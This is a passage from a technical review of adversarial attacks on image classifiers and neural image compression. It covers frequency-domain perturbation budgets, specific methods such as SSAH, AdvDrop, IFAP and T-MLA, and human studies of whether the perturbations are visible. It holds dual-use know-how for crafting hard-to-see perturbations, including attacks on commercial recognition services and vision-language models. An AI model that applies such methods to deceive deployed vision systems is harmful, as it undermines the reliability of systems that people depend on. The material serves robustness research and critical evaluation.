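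The limit for the finest pattern is also loose compared with other versions of the model. At (7,7), the limit of twice the threshold is an amplitude of 17 grey levels. In the 1993 revision, the threshold for that pattern is about 4 when the pattern fills an image of 784 blocks.

Deng and Karam judged visibility by looking at example images themselves and ran no test with observers. They saw colour artefacts from the low-frequency region, spirals from the middle one, and sparser but locally intense patterns from the high one. They call the middle-and-high version "nearly imperceptible". The all-band version, which had the highest fooling rates, looked to them about as visible as the pixel-limited perturbation, and they don't present it as hidden. The colour artefacts fit laboratory findings that people see coarse colour changes well. The formula covers only luminance, and Deng and Karam set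 no separate limits for colour.

The comparison with the pixel-limited attack is also weak because the two budgets were not matched for visibility. If all 64 bands reached their limits, the root-mean-square change would be 23.5 grey levels, more than twice what the pixel limit allows. Some of the gain could therefore come from a larger perturbation rather than from a better distribution over frequencies.

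### A tolerance that rises with frequency

In a follow-up, Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, attacked networks that identify materials and surfaces such as fabric or gravel. They replaced the single tolerance with one that depends on frequency:

$$\lambda(f) = \lambda_l\,(1 - S(f)) + \lambda_h\,S(f), \qquad S(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f - f_c)}}$$

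$S(f)$ is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1 around the cut-off frequency $f_c$, which they set to 4 cycles per degree. The tolerance is close to $\lambda_l$ far below the cut-off and close to $\lambda_h$ far above it. For most of their image collections, $\lambda_l$ was 0 and $\lambda_h$ was between 1.5 and 3.

An attack with a low-frequency tolerance of 0 can still change some of what people see well. The table shows calculated values for $\lambda_l = 0$ and $\lambda_h = 3$, the setting used for a large collection of material photographs.

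| Pattern | Cycles per degree | Tolerance, in thresholds | Amplitude allowed, grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (0,2) | 4.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| (0,3) | 6.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| (7,7) | 20.4 | 3.0 | 25.8 |

Only the coarsest patterns stay below their visibility thresholds. The cut-off lies in the middle of the range where people see contrast best, so the tolerance for (0,3), one of the most visible patterns in the model, is already 2.7 times its threshold. This setting is stricter than the one in the ImageNet attack for the coarsest stripes and looser for nearly all other patterns.

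The follow-up also changed how the attack stays within the limits. A neural network, the generator, receives a fixed random pattern and produces a number between −1 and 1 for each weight in each block and colour channel. Multiplying each number by its band's limit gives a weight that can't exceed that limit, so the weights don't need clipping. The researchers transform the perturbation back to pixels, add it to a batch of images, measure the target network's error and adjust the generator to increase that error. After training, they keep the perturbation and discard the generator.

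They tested four network designs on six collections of texture images. Averaged over the four designs, the attack's fooling rate ranged across the collections from 2.1 points below to 4.7 points above that of the best of five attacks with a pixel limit of 10. The frequency limits thus weakened the attack little, if at all. Adapting two of the older attacks to the same limits raised their average fooling rates on every collection, although on one by only 0.1 and 0.4 points.

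The attack lowered the average accuracy of networks trained to resist universal perturbations from 71.9% to 44.0%, while the strongest pixel-limited attack lowered it to 50.9%. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that adversarial training protects well against fine patterns. One possible reason is that the attack could change single pixels by far more than 10 levels, and the defence may not have prepared the networks for changes that large.

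Deng and Karam replaced the 64 thresholds with one constant for all bands, chosen to keep the fooling rate about the same, and compared the images. The version with 64 thresholds looked better and scored higher on a structural texture similarity index. This is the most useful evidence on visibility because it isolates the value of distributing the change according to a visibility model, which the comparison with pixel limits doesn't. In further tests on one network and one dataset, raising $\lambda_l$ made the perturbation far more visible than raising $\lambda_h$ did, and increased the fooling rate less. Moving the cut-off below 4 cycles per degree didn't increase the fooling rate further.

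All of these judgements rest on the similarity index and the researchers' eyes, which sometimes conflicted. In one example, the index rated a pixel-limited perturbation as less visible, but Deng and Karam disagreed because the index did not register colour distortions they could plainly see. They may well be right about that picture, but the index was their only objective measure, and it has no setting for viewing distance.

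### Removing low frequencies with a filter

A simpler rule uses no visibility model and forbids all changes below a chosen frequency. Zhang, Benz and colleagues applied it in 2021, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, with a high-pass filter in the Fourier transform of the whole image. The filter removes a central square of low frequencies and leaves the rest unchanged. In each round of the search, the attacker filters the current pattern, adds it to a batch of training images, computes the gradient through the filter and updates the pattern. The search therefore looks for a pattern that still works after filtering, whereas filtering a finished perturbation would remove part of the optimized pattern.

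With a square 60 frequencies wide, the fooling rate on VGG19 was 90.1%, compared with 94.4% without a filter. Across the five networks tested, filtering lowered the fooling rate by 0.3 to 8.3 points. All of these perturbations had a pixel limit of 10 grey levels. However, the algorithm as written clips before it filters, so individual pixels in the filtered pattern can exceed the limit.

The filter removes only about 7% of all frequencies from a 224-pixel image, less than its name suggests. Its width of 60 covers waves with up to 30 cycles across the image in each direction, or 4.4 cycles per degree on the desktop screen. All frequencies outside that square remain at full strength, including those just above 4.4 cycles per degree, which people see well and where (0,3) and (1,3) lie. The filter also treats 6 and 16 cycles per degree the same, although people need several times as much contrast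 to see the higher frequency. Zhang and colleagues call the result less visible and support this with example images.

They also conclude that a universal perturbation that fools most images is strictly a high-frequency phenomenon. Smoothing the perturbation did lower its success. In another test, they combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another and had VGG19 classify the mixture. With the border at 8 cycles across the image, the network gave the label of the high-frequency photograph 26.5% of the time and that of the low-frequency one 0.3% of the time. But 8 cycles across a 224-pixel image are only 1.2 cycles per degree on the desktop screen, so "high-frequency" here covers nearly everything people see well, including the whole of Deng and Karam's middle region. Once the frequencies are in common units, the two studies agree that universal attacks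 can succeed without the coarsest patterns and that much of their effect comes from the bands just above those.

### Penalties on low-frequency change

An attacker can also make low-frequency change expensive without forbidding it. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, built such an attack, known as SSAH. It computes a new perturbation for each image. The network turns every image into a list of internal features, and the attack moves these features away from those of the original and towards those of the most dissimilar image in the same batch. To this goal it adds a penalty:

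$$D_{lf}(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_1$$

The function $\phi$ splits an image with the Haar wavelet, discards the three sets of fine detail and rebuilds the image from the coarse part. This is the same as replacing each two-by-two square of pixels with its average. The penalty therefore adds up how much these averages change, and a change that cancels within every square adds nothing to it. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 relative to the attack's main goal. Unlike clipping, it doesn't guarantee a limit on low-frequency change, because the search may accept some if it helps the main goal enough.

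Luo and colleagues motivate the penalty with a picture in which dense bubbles hide a perturbation better than a smooth background does. This effect is contrast masking, but the penalty has no term for it. Averaging is linear, so $\phi(x) - \phi(x')$ depends only on the perturbation and is the same over bubbles as over a smooth background. In their illustrations, the perturbations do gather at edges and in textures as the search proceeds. The same perturbation incurs no lower penalty there, so the cause must be how the network responds to fine detail in those places.

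The penalty also misses some fairly visible patterns. For example, it is zero for stripes whose pixel changes along a row repeat +1, −1, −1, +1, because every pair averages to zero. These stripes have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, or about 8 cycles per degree on the desktop screen. At that frequency, Watson and colleagues' curve still gives 62% of peak sensitivity.

The table shows results on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the target. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a network's internal features over two sets of images, and lower values mean more similar sets. The last column is the average Euclidean distance between the coarse parts of the original and the altered image.

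| Attack | Success rate | Largest change, grey levels | FID | Low-frequency distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.98% | about 8 | 45.51 | 17.41 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 99.27% | about 10 | 12.14 | 0.67 |
| SSAH without the penalty | 98.56% | about 3 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | about 3 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

The penalty cut low-frequency distortion by 94% and lowered the attack's success rate by half a percentage point. However, the attack minimises almost the same quantity that the distortion score measures, so a low score is not independent evidence of invisibility. The same applies to competing methods. An attack that minimises perceived colour difference had the best colour score, 91 against 124 for SSAH, but did worse than SSAH on low-frequency distortion.

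SSAH had most of its FID advantage over the older attacks before the frequency penalty was added. Without the penalty, it already changed no pixel by more than about 3 grey levels. A scheme that slows the search once an image's features have moved far enough lowered FID by 1.20, and the frequency penalty lowered it by another 0.73. SSAH perturbations may well be hard to see, but this is largely because they are small.

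Carlini and Wagner's attack was also at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues set its confidence margin to 40, so the wrong class had to win by a wide margin, which generally requires a larger perturbation. Even so, its Euclidean distance on ImageNet was smaller than that of SSAH. The published distances are useful only for ranking the attacks, because some on CIFAR-10 exceed the maximum possible under a pixel limit of 8/255.

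The low distortion scores come from attacks on an undefended network with known weights. Luo and colleagues also attacked three commercial recognition services with 200 images, allowing changes of up to 8 grey levels. They succeeded on 19% to 38% of the images, more than with any of the three other methods they tried. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SSAH lowered accuracy only from 85% to about 79%, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that adversarial training works well against fine perturbations. None of these experiments tested the images on human viewers.

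### A mask with a very large budget

Sui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations*, used a fixed mask to attack a different target, learned image compression, in which neural networks encode an image into a small file and decode it again. The attack adds a perturbation that makes the decoded picture unrecognisable. A binary mask selects half of the image's DCT weights, and a penalty discourages changes to that half.

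The published description of the mask is inconsistent. The stated aim is to hold the low frequencies fixed and change the high ones, but the text also describes penalising the higher half, which taken literally would hold the fine detail fixed. It isn't possible to tell from the illustrations and scores which version the program used.

The pixel limits of 32 and 64 grey levels matter more for visibility, and they are several times larger than in the attacks above. For one compression model at the limit of 32, the perturbed images had an average PSNR of 22.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 19 grey levels. At 64, the typical error was about 34. The penalty raised a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales from 0.83 to 0.91 at the smaller limit and from 0.68 to 0.83 at the larger one. Sui and colleagues take the higher scores as evidence of imperceptibility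 and call the perturbations almost unnoticeable, but the scores show only an improvement over a very conspicuous perturbation. An error of 19 grey levels exceeds the modelled threshold even for the finest DCT pattern at 60 cm, so viewers would probably notice it on any plain area.

### Comparison with a well-tuned older attack

*DASH*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, raises doubts about comparisons of this kind. It tests newer attacks designed for visual quality on adversarially trained networks, using 1,000 images from each of three collections. It also tests Carlini and Wagner's attack, which does not model human vision and only keeps the Euclidean distance small. The researchers tried several settings for this attack and reported the best.

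On ImageNet, the tuned 2016 attack succeeded on 98.5% of images with an SSIM of 0.98. Three recent attacks based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, did worse on both measures, succeeding on 76% to 93% of images with an SSIM between 0.71 and 0.89. *DASH* proposes a method that combines ten older attacks and holds up better when the defender processes the image first. However, the method's search uses SSIM, so its high SSIM scores are circular in the same way as SSAH's low-frequency scores.

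The *DASH* result is relevant to SSAH and the universal attacks with limits for each band, although its main comparison doesn't include them, because their advantage in visual quality was measured against older attacks that often ran at a single setting. Tuning the older attacks for the smallest successful change could narrow the gap, and any remaining gap would be a better estimate of what the frequency limits contribute.

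## Attack experiments that choose bands for each image or target network

The limits in a fixed table must be strict enough to hide a perturbation in the plainest part of any image. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image can allow more change where that image has texture. An attacker who studies several networks beforehand can pick frequencies that mislead all of them.

### Limits that follow the texture

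*Perception Improvement for Free* computes a separate limit for every weight in every 8 by 8 block of the image under attack. Each limit is a sensitivity factor multiplied by a masking factor. The sensitivity factor is the threshold for the weight's frequency band on a plain background. The masking factor depends on the block's content, as in Watson's masking rule.

Let $J$ be the table of limits for the whole image and $G_t$ the gradient of the network's error for the DCT weights at step $t$. The attacker then changes the weights $X$ by

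$$X_{t+1} = X_t + \frac{\beta_0}{T}\; J \odot G_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, $T$ is the number of steps (10 here) and $\beta_0$ sets the overall strength. If one weight has a limit of 5, another has a limit of 40 and their gradients are equal, the second moves eight times as far.

The paper's problem definition says that no weight may change by more than its entry in $J$. The update rule doesn't enforce this limit, because it never clips changes that exceed it. The rule also uses the gradient's size, not just its sign, so the total change has no fixed maximum. In practice, $J$ only scales the changes relative to one another, and the strength $\beta_0$ determines how visible the result is.

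A second version of the attack works on pixels. It computes a threshold for each pixel from the surrounding texture and brightness. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so the total change does have a limit, at 2.2 to 2.35 times the modelled threshold. The researchers justify exceeding the threshold with "informal studies" in which this did little harm.

Image-dependent limits also vary greatly with the model of human vision used to set them. The pixel version's formula lets a plain black area change by 17 grey levels and a plain white one by 6, whereas Watson's rule gives dark blocks the lowest thresholds. The two differ partly because Watson treated pixel values as proportional to luminance, while on an ordinary screen one grey level near black changes the luminance very little.

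To test transfer, the researchers computed perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet images on one network, Inception-v3, and tried them on six others, three of which had undergone adversarial training. They added their limits to three older attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 14 grey levels. The first attack takes a single step, the second takes several steps and accumulates the gradients (momentum), and the third randomly transforms the image while computing the perturbation.

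In the first comparison, they set the strengths so that average success over the six networks was about the same with and without the DCT limits. The table shows the two halves of that average separately, in percent.

| Attack | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 33.5 | 22.0 |
| Single step with DCT limits | 28.4 | 31.2 |
| Momentum | 49.2 | 28.0 |
| Momentum with DCT limits | 42.3 | 36.7 |
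| Random transformations | 66.9 | 32.1 |
| Random transformations with DCT limits | 55.2 | 45.8 |

The limits lowered the attacks' success rates by 5 to 12 percentage points on ordinary networks and raised them by 9 to 14 on adversarially trained ones. The paper doesn't explain the increase. One possible reason is that the attacks have no pixel limit, as in Deng and Karam's attack on texture recognition. Masking may also contribute, because it allows the perturbation into coarser bands wherever a block has strong content in those bands.

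In the second comparison, the researchers reduced the pixel budget of the older attacks until their images had about the same FSIMc score as those from the new method. FSIMc measures image quality by comparing local features of two colour images, and reaches 1 when they match. At these similar scores, the DCT limits raised average success by 10.1 percentage points for the single-step attack, 11.5 for momentum and 13.1 for random transformations. The pixel version also follows the image's texture but gained only 1.9 to 4.5 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from working with frequencies. However, the two versions also use the gradient differently.

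"Comparable quality" here means an equal FSIMc score, which is a computed quantity, and the paper states no viewing distance.

### One greyscale limit for three colours

The researchers computed the limits from a greyscale version of the image and copied them to the red, green and blue channels. They knew of colour models but chose the simpler greyscale model to show the effect of image structure.

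This choice leaves room for larger changes unused, mostly in blue, where Ahumada and colleagues' thresholds are highest, and doesn't hide the perturbation well enough elsewhere. The greyscale version also loses texture that consists only of colour. Red petals among green leaves of the same brightness look flat in grey, so the rule treats the area as having no texture to hide a change. Each channel also follows its own gradient, so the perturbation includes changes of tint that the brightness limits don't account for.

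Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, had tried to control colour with a much cruder rule. Their attack required the gradients of all three channels to have the same sign, so that a pixel became lighter or darker while its hue stayed roughly the same. It also changed only pixels where a measure of fine detail exceeded a cut-off. To calculate this measure, they compared each pixel with the average of its neighbours above and below and with the average of those to the left and right, and took the smaller difference.

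They had first tried the opposite, hiding the perturbation in colour, because people see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness. When they converted the perturbation to a format that separates colour from brightness and removed the brightness part, the attack mostly failed. A rougher version changed only pixels whose colour channels moved in opposite directions, and it left coloured speckles that looked worse than the ordinary attack.

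Colour changes may have been so conspicuous because the images were small. Ho and Wookey used 100 CIFAR-10 images, which are only about 1 cm wide on the desktop screen at their stored size. When the images are enlarged eightfold, the finest stripes a row of pixels can show have 2.1 cycles per degree, a frequency at which people see changes of tint fairly well.

Ho and Wookey judged the images themselves, and most of those from the ordinary single-step attack already looked unchanged to them. Among the few that didn't, the final attack made some look better and others worse. It failed on pictures with little fine detail, where it forced large changes into the few pixels that passed the cut-off. Image-dependent rules share this problem because an image with little texture can hide only a small perturbation, however the attacker distributes it.

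### Removing detail instead of adding a pattern

AdvDrop, which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead removes detail that is already in the image. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) treats adding and dropping information as separate ways to make an adversarial example and proposes a method that does both.

AdvDrop rounds each DCT coefficient of an image to the nearest multiple of a step, as JPEG does. It adjusts the steps until the rounding makes the network misclassify the image, rather than taking them from a fixed table as JPEG does.

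Suppose the step is 20. A weight of 7 becomes 0, so that detail disappears. A weight of 13 becomes 20, so rounding can also strengthen a detail. A weight of 0 stays 0. For a weight $c$ and a step $q$, the change $e$ satisfies

$$|e| \le \min\left(|c|,\; \frac{q}{2}\right)$$

The image's content therefore limits the change without any model of human vision. A perfectly plain sky has nothing to remove, so it gains no grain. A sky that gradually lightens towards the horizon is riskier, because removing the small weights of its coarse patterns can leave steps in brightness at the block borders, as in a heavily compressed JPEG.

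This limit doesn't guarantee invisibility. Under Watson's rule, a weight of 100 with a threshold of 10 on plain grey can hide a change of about 50, but deleting the weight changes it by 100. By the same formula, deleting any weight larger than its threshold on plain grey makes a bigger change than the image can hide, so the attacker can safely delete only details that were already invisible. Yin and colleagues showed that networks can use such faint detail, but it isn't clear from this alone how often deleting only the invisible part would be enough to mislead one.

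### Frequencies that networks share and people see poorly

None of the methods so far measures beforehand which frequencies mislead networks. In 2024, researchers combined such measurements with a human sensitivity curve in a single selection procedure for the Fourier transform of the whole image:

1. They trained five networks of different designs on the same images and made a heat map for each, which gives the network's error rate for noise at every frequency.
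2. In each map, they marked a fixed share of the frequencies with the highest error rates.
3. They kept the frequencies that at least two networks had in common and discarded the rest as insensitive.
4. They gave each remaining frequency two scores, its error rate and its distance from zero frequency. The second score stands for how hard the frequency is to see.
5. They sorted the frequencies into two groups with K-means. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

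The group with the higher scores became the target region. The attack then adds to its main goal a penalty that depends on how much of the perturbation lies in the other two regions compared with the target region. The penalty pushes the perturbation towards the target region but still allows changes elsewhere.

This selection accounts for human vision less well than it seems to. The researchers started from a published contrast sensitivity function but replaced it with a rule of thumb that sensitivity at middle and high frequencies is roughly inversely proportional to frequency. The resulting score depends only on a frequency's position in the Fourier transform and ignores viewing distance and the screen. K-means also always splits the frequencies into two groups, even when people can easily see all of them. The border between the groups depends on how the attacker weights the two scores,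 not on a visibility threshold.

The sensitive regions measured in the five networks overlapped considerably, so an attack that targets those regions may also work on a network the attacker hasn't seen. But all five were convolutional networks trained on the same data, and the overlap may be smaller for other designs.

The researchers compared the attack with six older ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using the same maximum pixel change for all of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, its PSNR was about 4 to 8 decibels higher than that of the other methods when any wrong label counted as success. When the attack had to produce a particular label, its PSNR was 4 to 6 decibels higher than that of a relatively good older attack. The attack also transferred better than a strong older transfer attack, and its perturbations were mostly in the detailed parts of the images rather than the smooth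 ones.

PSNR doesn't depend on frequency, so moving a perturbation to finer bands can't raise it. A gain of 4 to 8 decibels means the typical error was 37% to 60% smaller. Much of the improvement in appearance may therefore come from smaller changes within the same pixel limit. The perturbations also had the lowest share of low frequencies, but the penalty enforces this.

Another limitation is that the images have only 32 or 64 pixels per side. Viewers normally enlarge them, which makes fine patterns easier to see.

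### Giving the perturbation the image's own spectrum

The 2024 procedure still follows the older rule of staying at high frequencies. Yoshida and Okuda abandoned that rule in December 2025 with Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP). Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), which announced the work, describes two stages. The attacker first computes a perturbation from the network's gradients, then transforms it with the DCT and adjusts its strength at each frequency to follow the image's spectral envelope, which outlines how strong the image is across frequencies.

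A perturbation shaped like a photograph is strongest at low frequencies, where human sight is sharp, so it has to rely on masking to stay hidden. Legge and Foley's measurements give some support to the idea that masking can hide it, because their strongest mask raised the detection threshold most when its frequency matched the signal's. But their mask was also in the same place as the signal, and an envelope for a whole image doesn't show where in the image each frequency occurs.

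Suppose an attacker changes the weight at (0,3) by 10 in two blocks of a photograph, one showing gravel and one showing clear sky. Deng and Karam's threshold on plain grey is 3.9. If the gravel block has a weight of 100 at that position, Watson's rule raises the threshold to about 38, and Solomon and colleagues' lower exponent raises it to about 11, so the change stays below the threshold in either case. In the sky block the weight is close to zero, so the threshold stays at 3.9 and the change is 2.6 times as large. A change of 10 at (7,7), where the threshold is 34, would stay below that threshold in both blocks for a viewer at 60 cm.

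A perturbation kept to high frequencies is thus harder to notice in plain areas, while one that follows the image's spectrum can use bands that networks respond to strongly. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) suggests that either choice can work against vision-language models. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 400 samples, attacks succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies and 82% when confined to high ones.

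Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects and textures such as terrain and fabrics. According to Doshisha University, IFAP's altered images were clearly closer to the originals in structure and texture than those made by existing methods, and they still fooled a wide range of networks. The university's announcement gives no figures for these results.

One of the scores, Freq_Cossim, is new and measures how closely the shape of the perturbation's spectrum matches that of the image. IFAP is designed to produce this match, so it should score well. The score also can't measure visibility on its own, because cosine similarity ignores overall strength. Making every part of the perturbation ten times as strong would make it far more visible without changing the score.

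Yoshida and Okuda also found that IFAP perturbations survived JPEG compression and blurring better than others. Doshisha University attributes this to how well the perturbation blends into the image's textures. A simpler possible explanation is that both operations mainly remove fine detail, so a perturbation with more of its strength at low frequencies loses less. Separating the two explanations would require comparing IFAP with a perturbation that has the same amount of low-frequency change but a different shape.

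IFAP matches the perturbation's spectrum to the image's partly to make automatic detection harder. Ordinary perturbations can leave unusual frequency patterns that a filter detects. A perturbation can pass such a filter and still be visible to people.

### A wavelet attack on image compression

In *T-MLA*, Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025) used a wavelet transform to attack neural image compression, which Sui and colleagues had attacked with a DCT mask. Both attacks aim to spoil the decoded picture. In *T-MLA*, the attacker has full access to the compression network.

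The attack applies the Haar wavelet three times and changes each coefficient $W$ with an adjustable number $N$:

$$\tilde{W} = \operatorname{sign}(W)\,\log\!\left(e^{|W|} + N\right) \approx W + \operatorname{sign}(W)\,N\,e^{-|W|}$$

The factor $e^{-|W|}$ shrinks the change where the image has strong content. Kalmykov and colleagues reason that large coefficients belong to edges and contours, where a change would visibly damage the picture. Contrast masking is a reason to do the opposite, because strong content makes changes of the same kind harder to see. The factor has little effect at the finest scale, though. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a detail with an amplitude of about 25 grey levels has a coefficient of 0.2, which reduces the change by only 18%.

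The limits on $N$ probably do more to hide the perturbation. They rise by a factor of 1.8 with each finer scale. The table uses the published settings to show roughly how much one coefficient at its limit changes each pixel it covers when the image's own content is close to zero.

| Scale | Cycles per degree on the desktop screen | Change, grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | 16.5 | 12 |
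| Second | 8.3 | 3 |
| Third | 4.1 | 1 |
| Coarse remainder | lower | 0.5 |

These limits resemble a table derived from human sensitivity, although Kalmykov and colleagues based them on how the coefficients of photographs grow with scale.

The attack also aims for a PSNR of 50 or 55 decibels for the input, depending on the compression network, and 25 decibels for the output after compression. Because the attack aims for a high input PSNR, that score isn't independent evidence that the perturbation is invisible. The next table gives typical errors in grey levels, calculated from the average PSNR over three image collections. The middle method in each group applies the same logarithmic rule directly to pixels.

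| Compression network | Attack | Change to the input | Error after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020-Anchor | Projected gradient descent | 2.5 | 92 |
| | Rule on pixels | 1.7 | 22 |
| | T-MLA | 0.4 | 14 |
| Cheng2020-Attention | Projected gradient descent | 7.5 | 122 |
| | Rule on pixels | 3.6 | 6 |
| | T-MLA | 0.9 | 14 |
| LIC-TCM | Projected gradient descent | 4.9 | 72 |
| | Rule on pixels | 3.7 | 47 |
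| | T-MLA | 0.5 | 13 |

The paper's abstract describes the older attacks as having comparable success, but projected gradient descent did five to nine times as much damage as T-MLA. It could presumably have matched T-MLA's damage with a smaller change. The comparison on Cheng2020-Attention is fairer, because the wavelet version changed the input less than the pixel version and also did more damage. On one image collection, an improved form of gradient descent changed the images by 2 grey levels and did about as much damage as T-MLA did with a change of 0.4.

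Changes this small may well be invisible, but they could also be lost when the image is saved. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so rounding removes any change of less than half a level. The published algorithm keeps pixel values within the valid range but doesn't round them during the search. Saving would mostly remove changes spread evenly over the image, though changes could survive where the attack concentrates them on a few pixels.

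Smooth images lost more quality under this attack than textured ones. A larger perturbation would also be hardest to hide in smooth images, because their plain areas mask it least.

### Overlapping patterns instead of blocks

A DCT block has as many weights as pixels. Kouni and colleagues instead use an overcomplete transform, which has more patterns than pixels, so it can represent the same image in several ways. Their patterns are Gabor functions, stripes that fade out smoothly to the sides. The patterns overlap, so there are no block borders.

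They also replace the separate limits for each band with one limit on a weighted total. If $\Psi$ turns a perturbation $\delta$ into its Gabor weights and $D$ holds one importance factor per pattern, the condition is

$$\delta^{T} M\,\delta \le \varepsilon^2, \qquad M = \Psi^{*} D\,\Psi$$

A pattern's factor in $D$ is close to one divided by its average overlap with the other patterns, which prevents near-duplicates from dominating the total. Kouni and colleagues cite the similarity between Gabor functions and visual processing as a reason to expect good visual quality. But $D$ doesn't include the human sensitivity curve or the content of the image, so the rule doesn't account for which changes people can see.

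The experiments' settings also leave little choice of frequency. With the chosen spacing, the published definition produces only the zero and highest possible stripe frequencies along each side, for both the 224-pixel and 32-pixel images. The experiments therefore test a particular shape of budget rather than a fine selection of bands.

The attack transferred very well. The table shows average success rates, in percent, for perturbations that Kouni and colleagues computed on one network and tested on another. The comparison attacks are AutoAttack, a standard combination of pixel attacks, and a version of projected gradient descent that uses the Fourier transform. Both could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100.

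| Images and target networks | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | Fourier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.5 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 63.4 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 96.5 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 85.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 |

The comparison depends on how the budgets are matched. Kouni and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ so that their set of allowed perturbations had the same volume as the set allowed by the pixel budget, but equal volume doesn't mean equal visibility. In two dimensions, an ellipse that extends 10 units from its center in one direction and 0.1 in the other has the same area as a circle of radius 1, yet it allows a change ten times as large.

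The results at double the budget give some reason to suspect such a difference. AutoAttack's average success rate against ordinary ImageNet networks rose from 33.6% to 44.0%, while the Gabor attack's rose only from 74.5% to 75.4%. The Gabor attack's perturbations may already have been large at the smaller budget, although its success could have levelled off for other reasons. Kouni and colleagues report SSIM only for example images, where their attack scored higher than the other two. Average scores over all images at equal success rates would allow a better comparison.

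### What an attacker has to know for each rule

The rules require different information. All of them use the gradients of a target or stand-in network, so the table leaves those gradients out.

| Rule | About the image | About networks | About the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT limits with masking | Weights in each block | – | Sensitivity to each band, and so screen and distance |
| AdvDrop | Weights in each block | – | – |
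| Selection by heat map and sensitivity | – | Error rates of several networks at every frequency | Only that finer patterns are harder to see |
| IFAP | Overall spectrum | – | – |
| T-MLA | Wavelet coefficients | – | – |
| Gabor limit | – | – | – |

Only the first rule uses modelled visibility thresholds, and an attacker can still exceed them by raising the perturbation's strength. The others rely on the image's statistics, the order of the frequencies or a general similarity to human vision, so an attacker using them must find another way to choose a strength that keeps the perturbation hard to see.

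Heat maps take the most preparation because the attacker has to test several networks at every frequency. This may be unnecessary against a known network. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that white-box attacks shift their perturbations towards the frequencies the target is sensitive to, without the attacker selecting them beforehand. Heat maps are more useful when the target is unknown and the attacker wants to avoid frequencies that mislead only the stand-in network.

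Rules that depend on the image need less preparation but more computation per image. T-MLA takes about 20 minutes for one 768 by 512 pixel image on a data-centre GPU with the fastest of its three compression networks. A universal perturbation, once computed, only has to be added to each new image.

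## Tests of whether people notice the perturbed images

In most of the attack experiments so far, only the researchers judged whether the perturbations were visible. Other studies showed adversarial images to groups of observers and counted their answers. The share of altered images that people noticed ranged from almost none to nearly nine in ten. These studies differed in both the strength of the perturbations and the task they gave participants.

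### What "invisible" means in each task

Whether people notice a change to an image can depend on the task they are given. Suppose someone shifts a photograph sideways by one pixel. A viewer who switches back and forth between the two versions in the same place on the screen sees the picture jump. If the versions are side by side, few people would find a difference. Someone who sees only the shifted version notices nothing odd and can easily name the object.

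Alternating the original and perturbed images is the strictest test because any difference shows up as flicker or movement. Side-by-side comparison is less strict because viewers have to remember one image while they look at the other. When viewers judge a single image, a change can escape notice if it looks like something a camera or ordinary compression could have produced. Asking viewers to name the object is by far the least strict test. In the study by Sharif and colleagues, people could still name most objects in one set of images whose changes were probably obvious.

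The right task depends on whether the viewer has both the original image and the perturbed one. An artist who perturbs her own work before posting it has both, while a stranger scrolling past sees only one version.

Some studies instead ask which of two images looks more realistic. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), one attack recolours a photograph and another changes its texture. For each attack, online workers (598 in total) saw pairs of an original and an altered image for three seconds. They picked the recoloured image as the realistic one 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell. With at least 6,000 answers per attack, even the gap between 47.6% and 50% is probably not due to chance. People may still have noticed that the colours differed without knowing which were real, so a near-even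 result doesn't show that they missed the change.

### Comparisons with the original

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, tested a side-by-side comparison. They made two adversarial versions of each of 80 ImageNet photographs, and the network assigned both to a chosen wrong class with 99% certainty. One attack could change every pixel. The other changed only pixels in complex regions, which it found by calculating the local entropy:

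$$S = -\sum_p p \log p$$

Here each $p$ is the share of a pixel's neighbourhood that falls into one range of grey values. The entropy $S$ is close to zero in a plain sky and high where many different values occur. The attack left pixels with low entropy unchanged.

The 35 participants saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and answered "identical" or "different". In a third of the pairs, the two images were identical. On average, participants answered "identical" in more than half of the trials for the second attack and in fewer than half for the first, a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations.

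When participants compared the second kind of image with the original, they called the two identical significantly less often than they did for truly identical pairs. This contradicts Göpfert and colleagues' conclusion that people don't perceive the second kind of image as different from the original. The perturbation was hard to see, but some participants sometimes noticed it.

The experiment is direct evidence that complex image content hides perturbations from people. It doesn't show which frequencies are hidden, because entropy depends on the grey values in a neighbourhood, not on their arrangement. Smooth shading can have the same entropy as gravel with the same grey values, although gravel should mask fine patterns much better.

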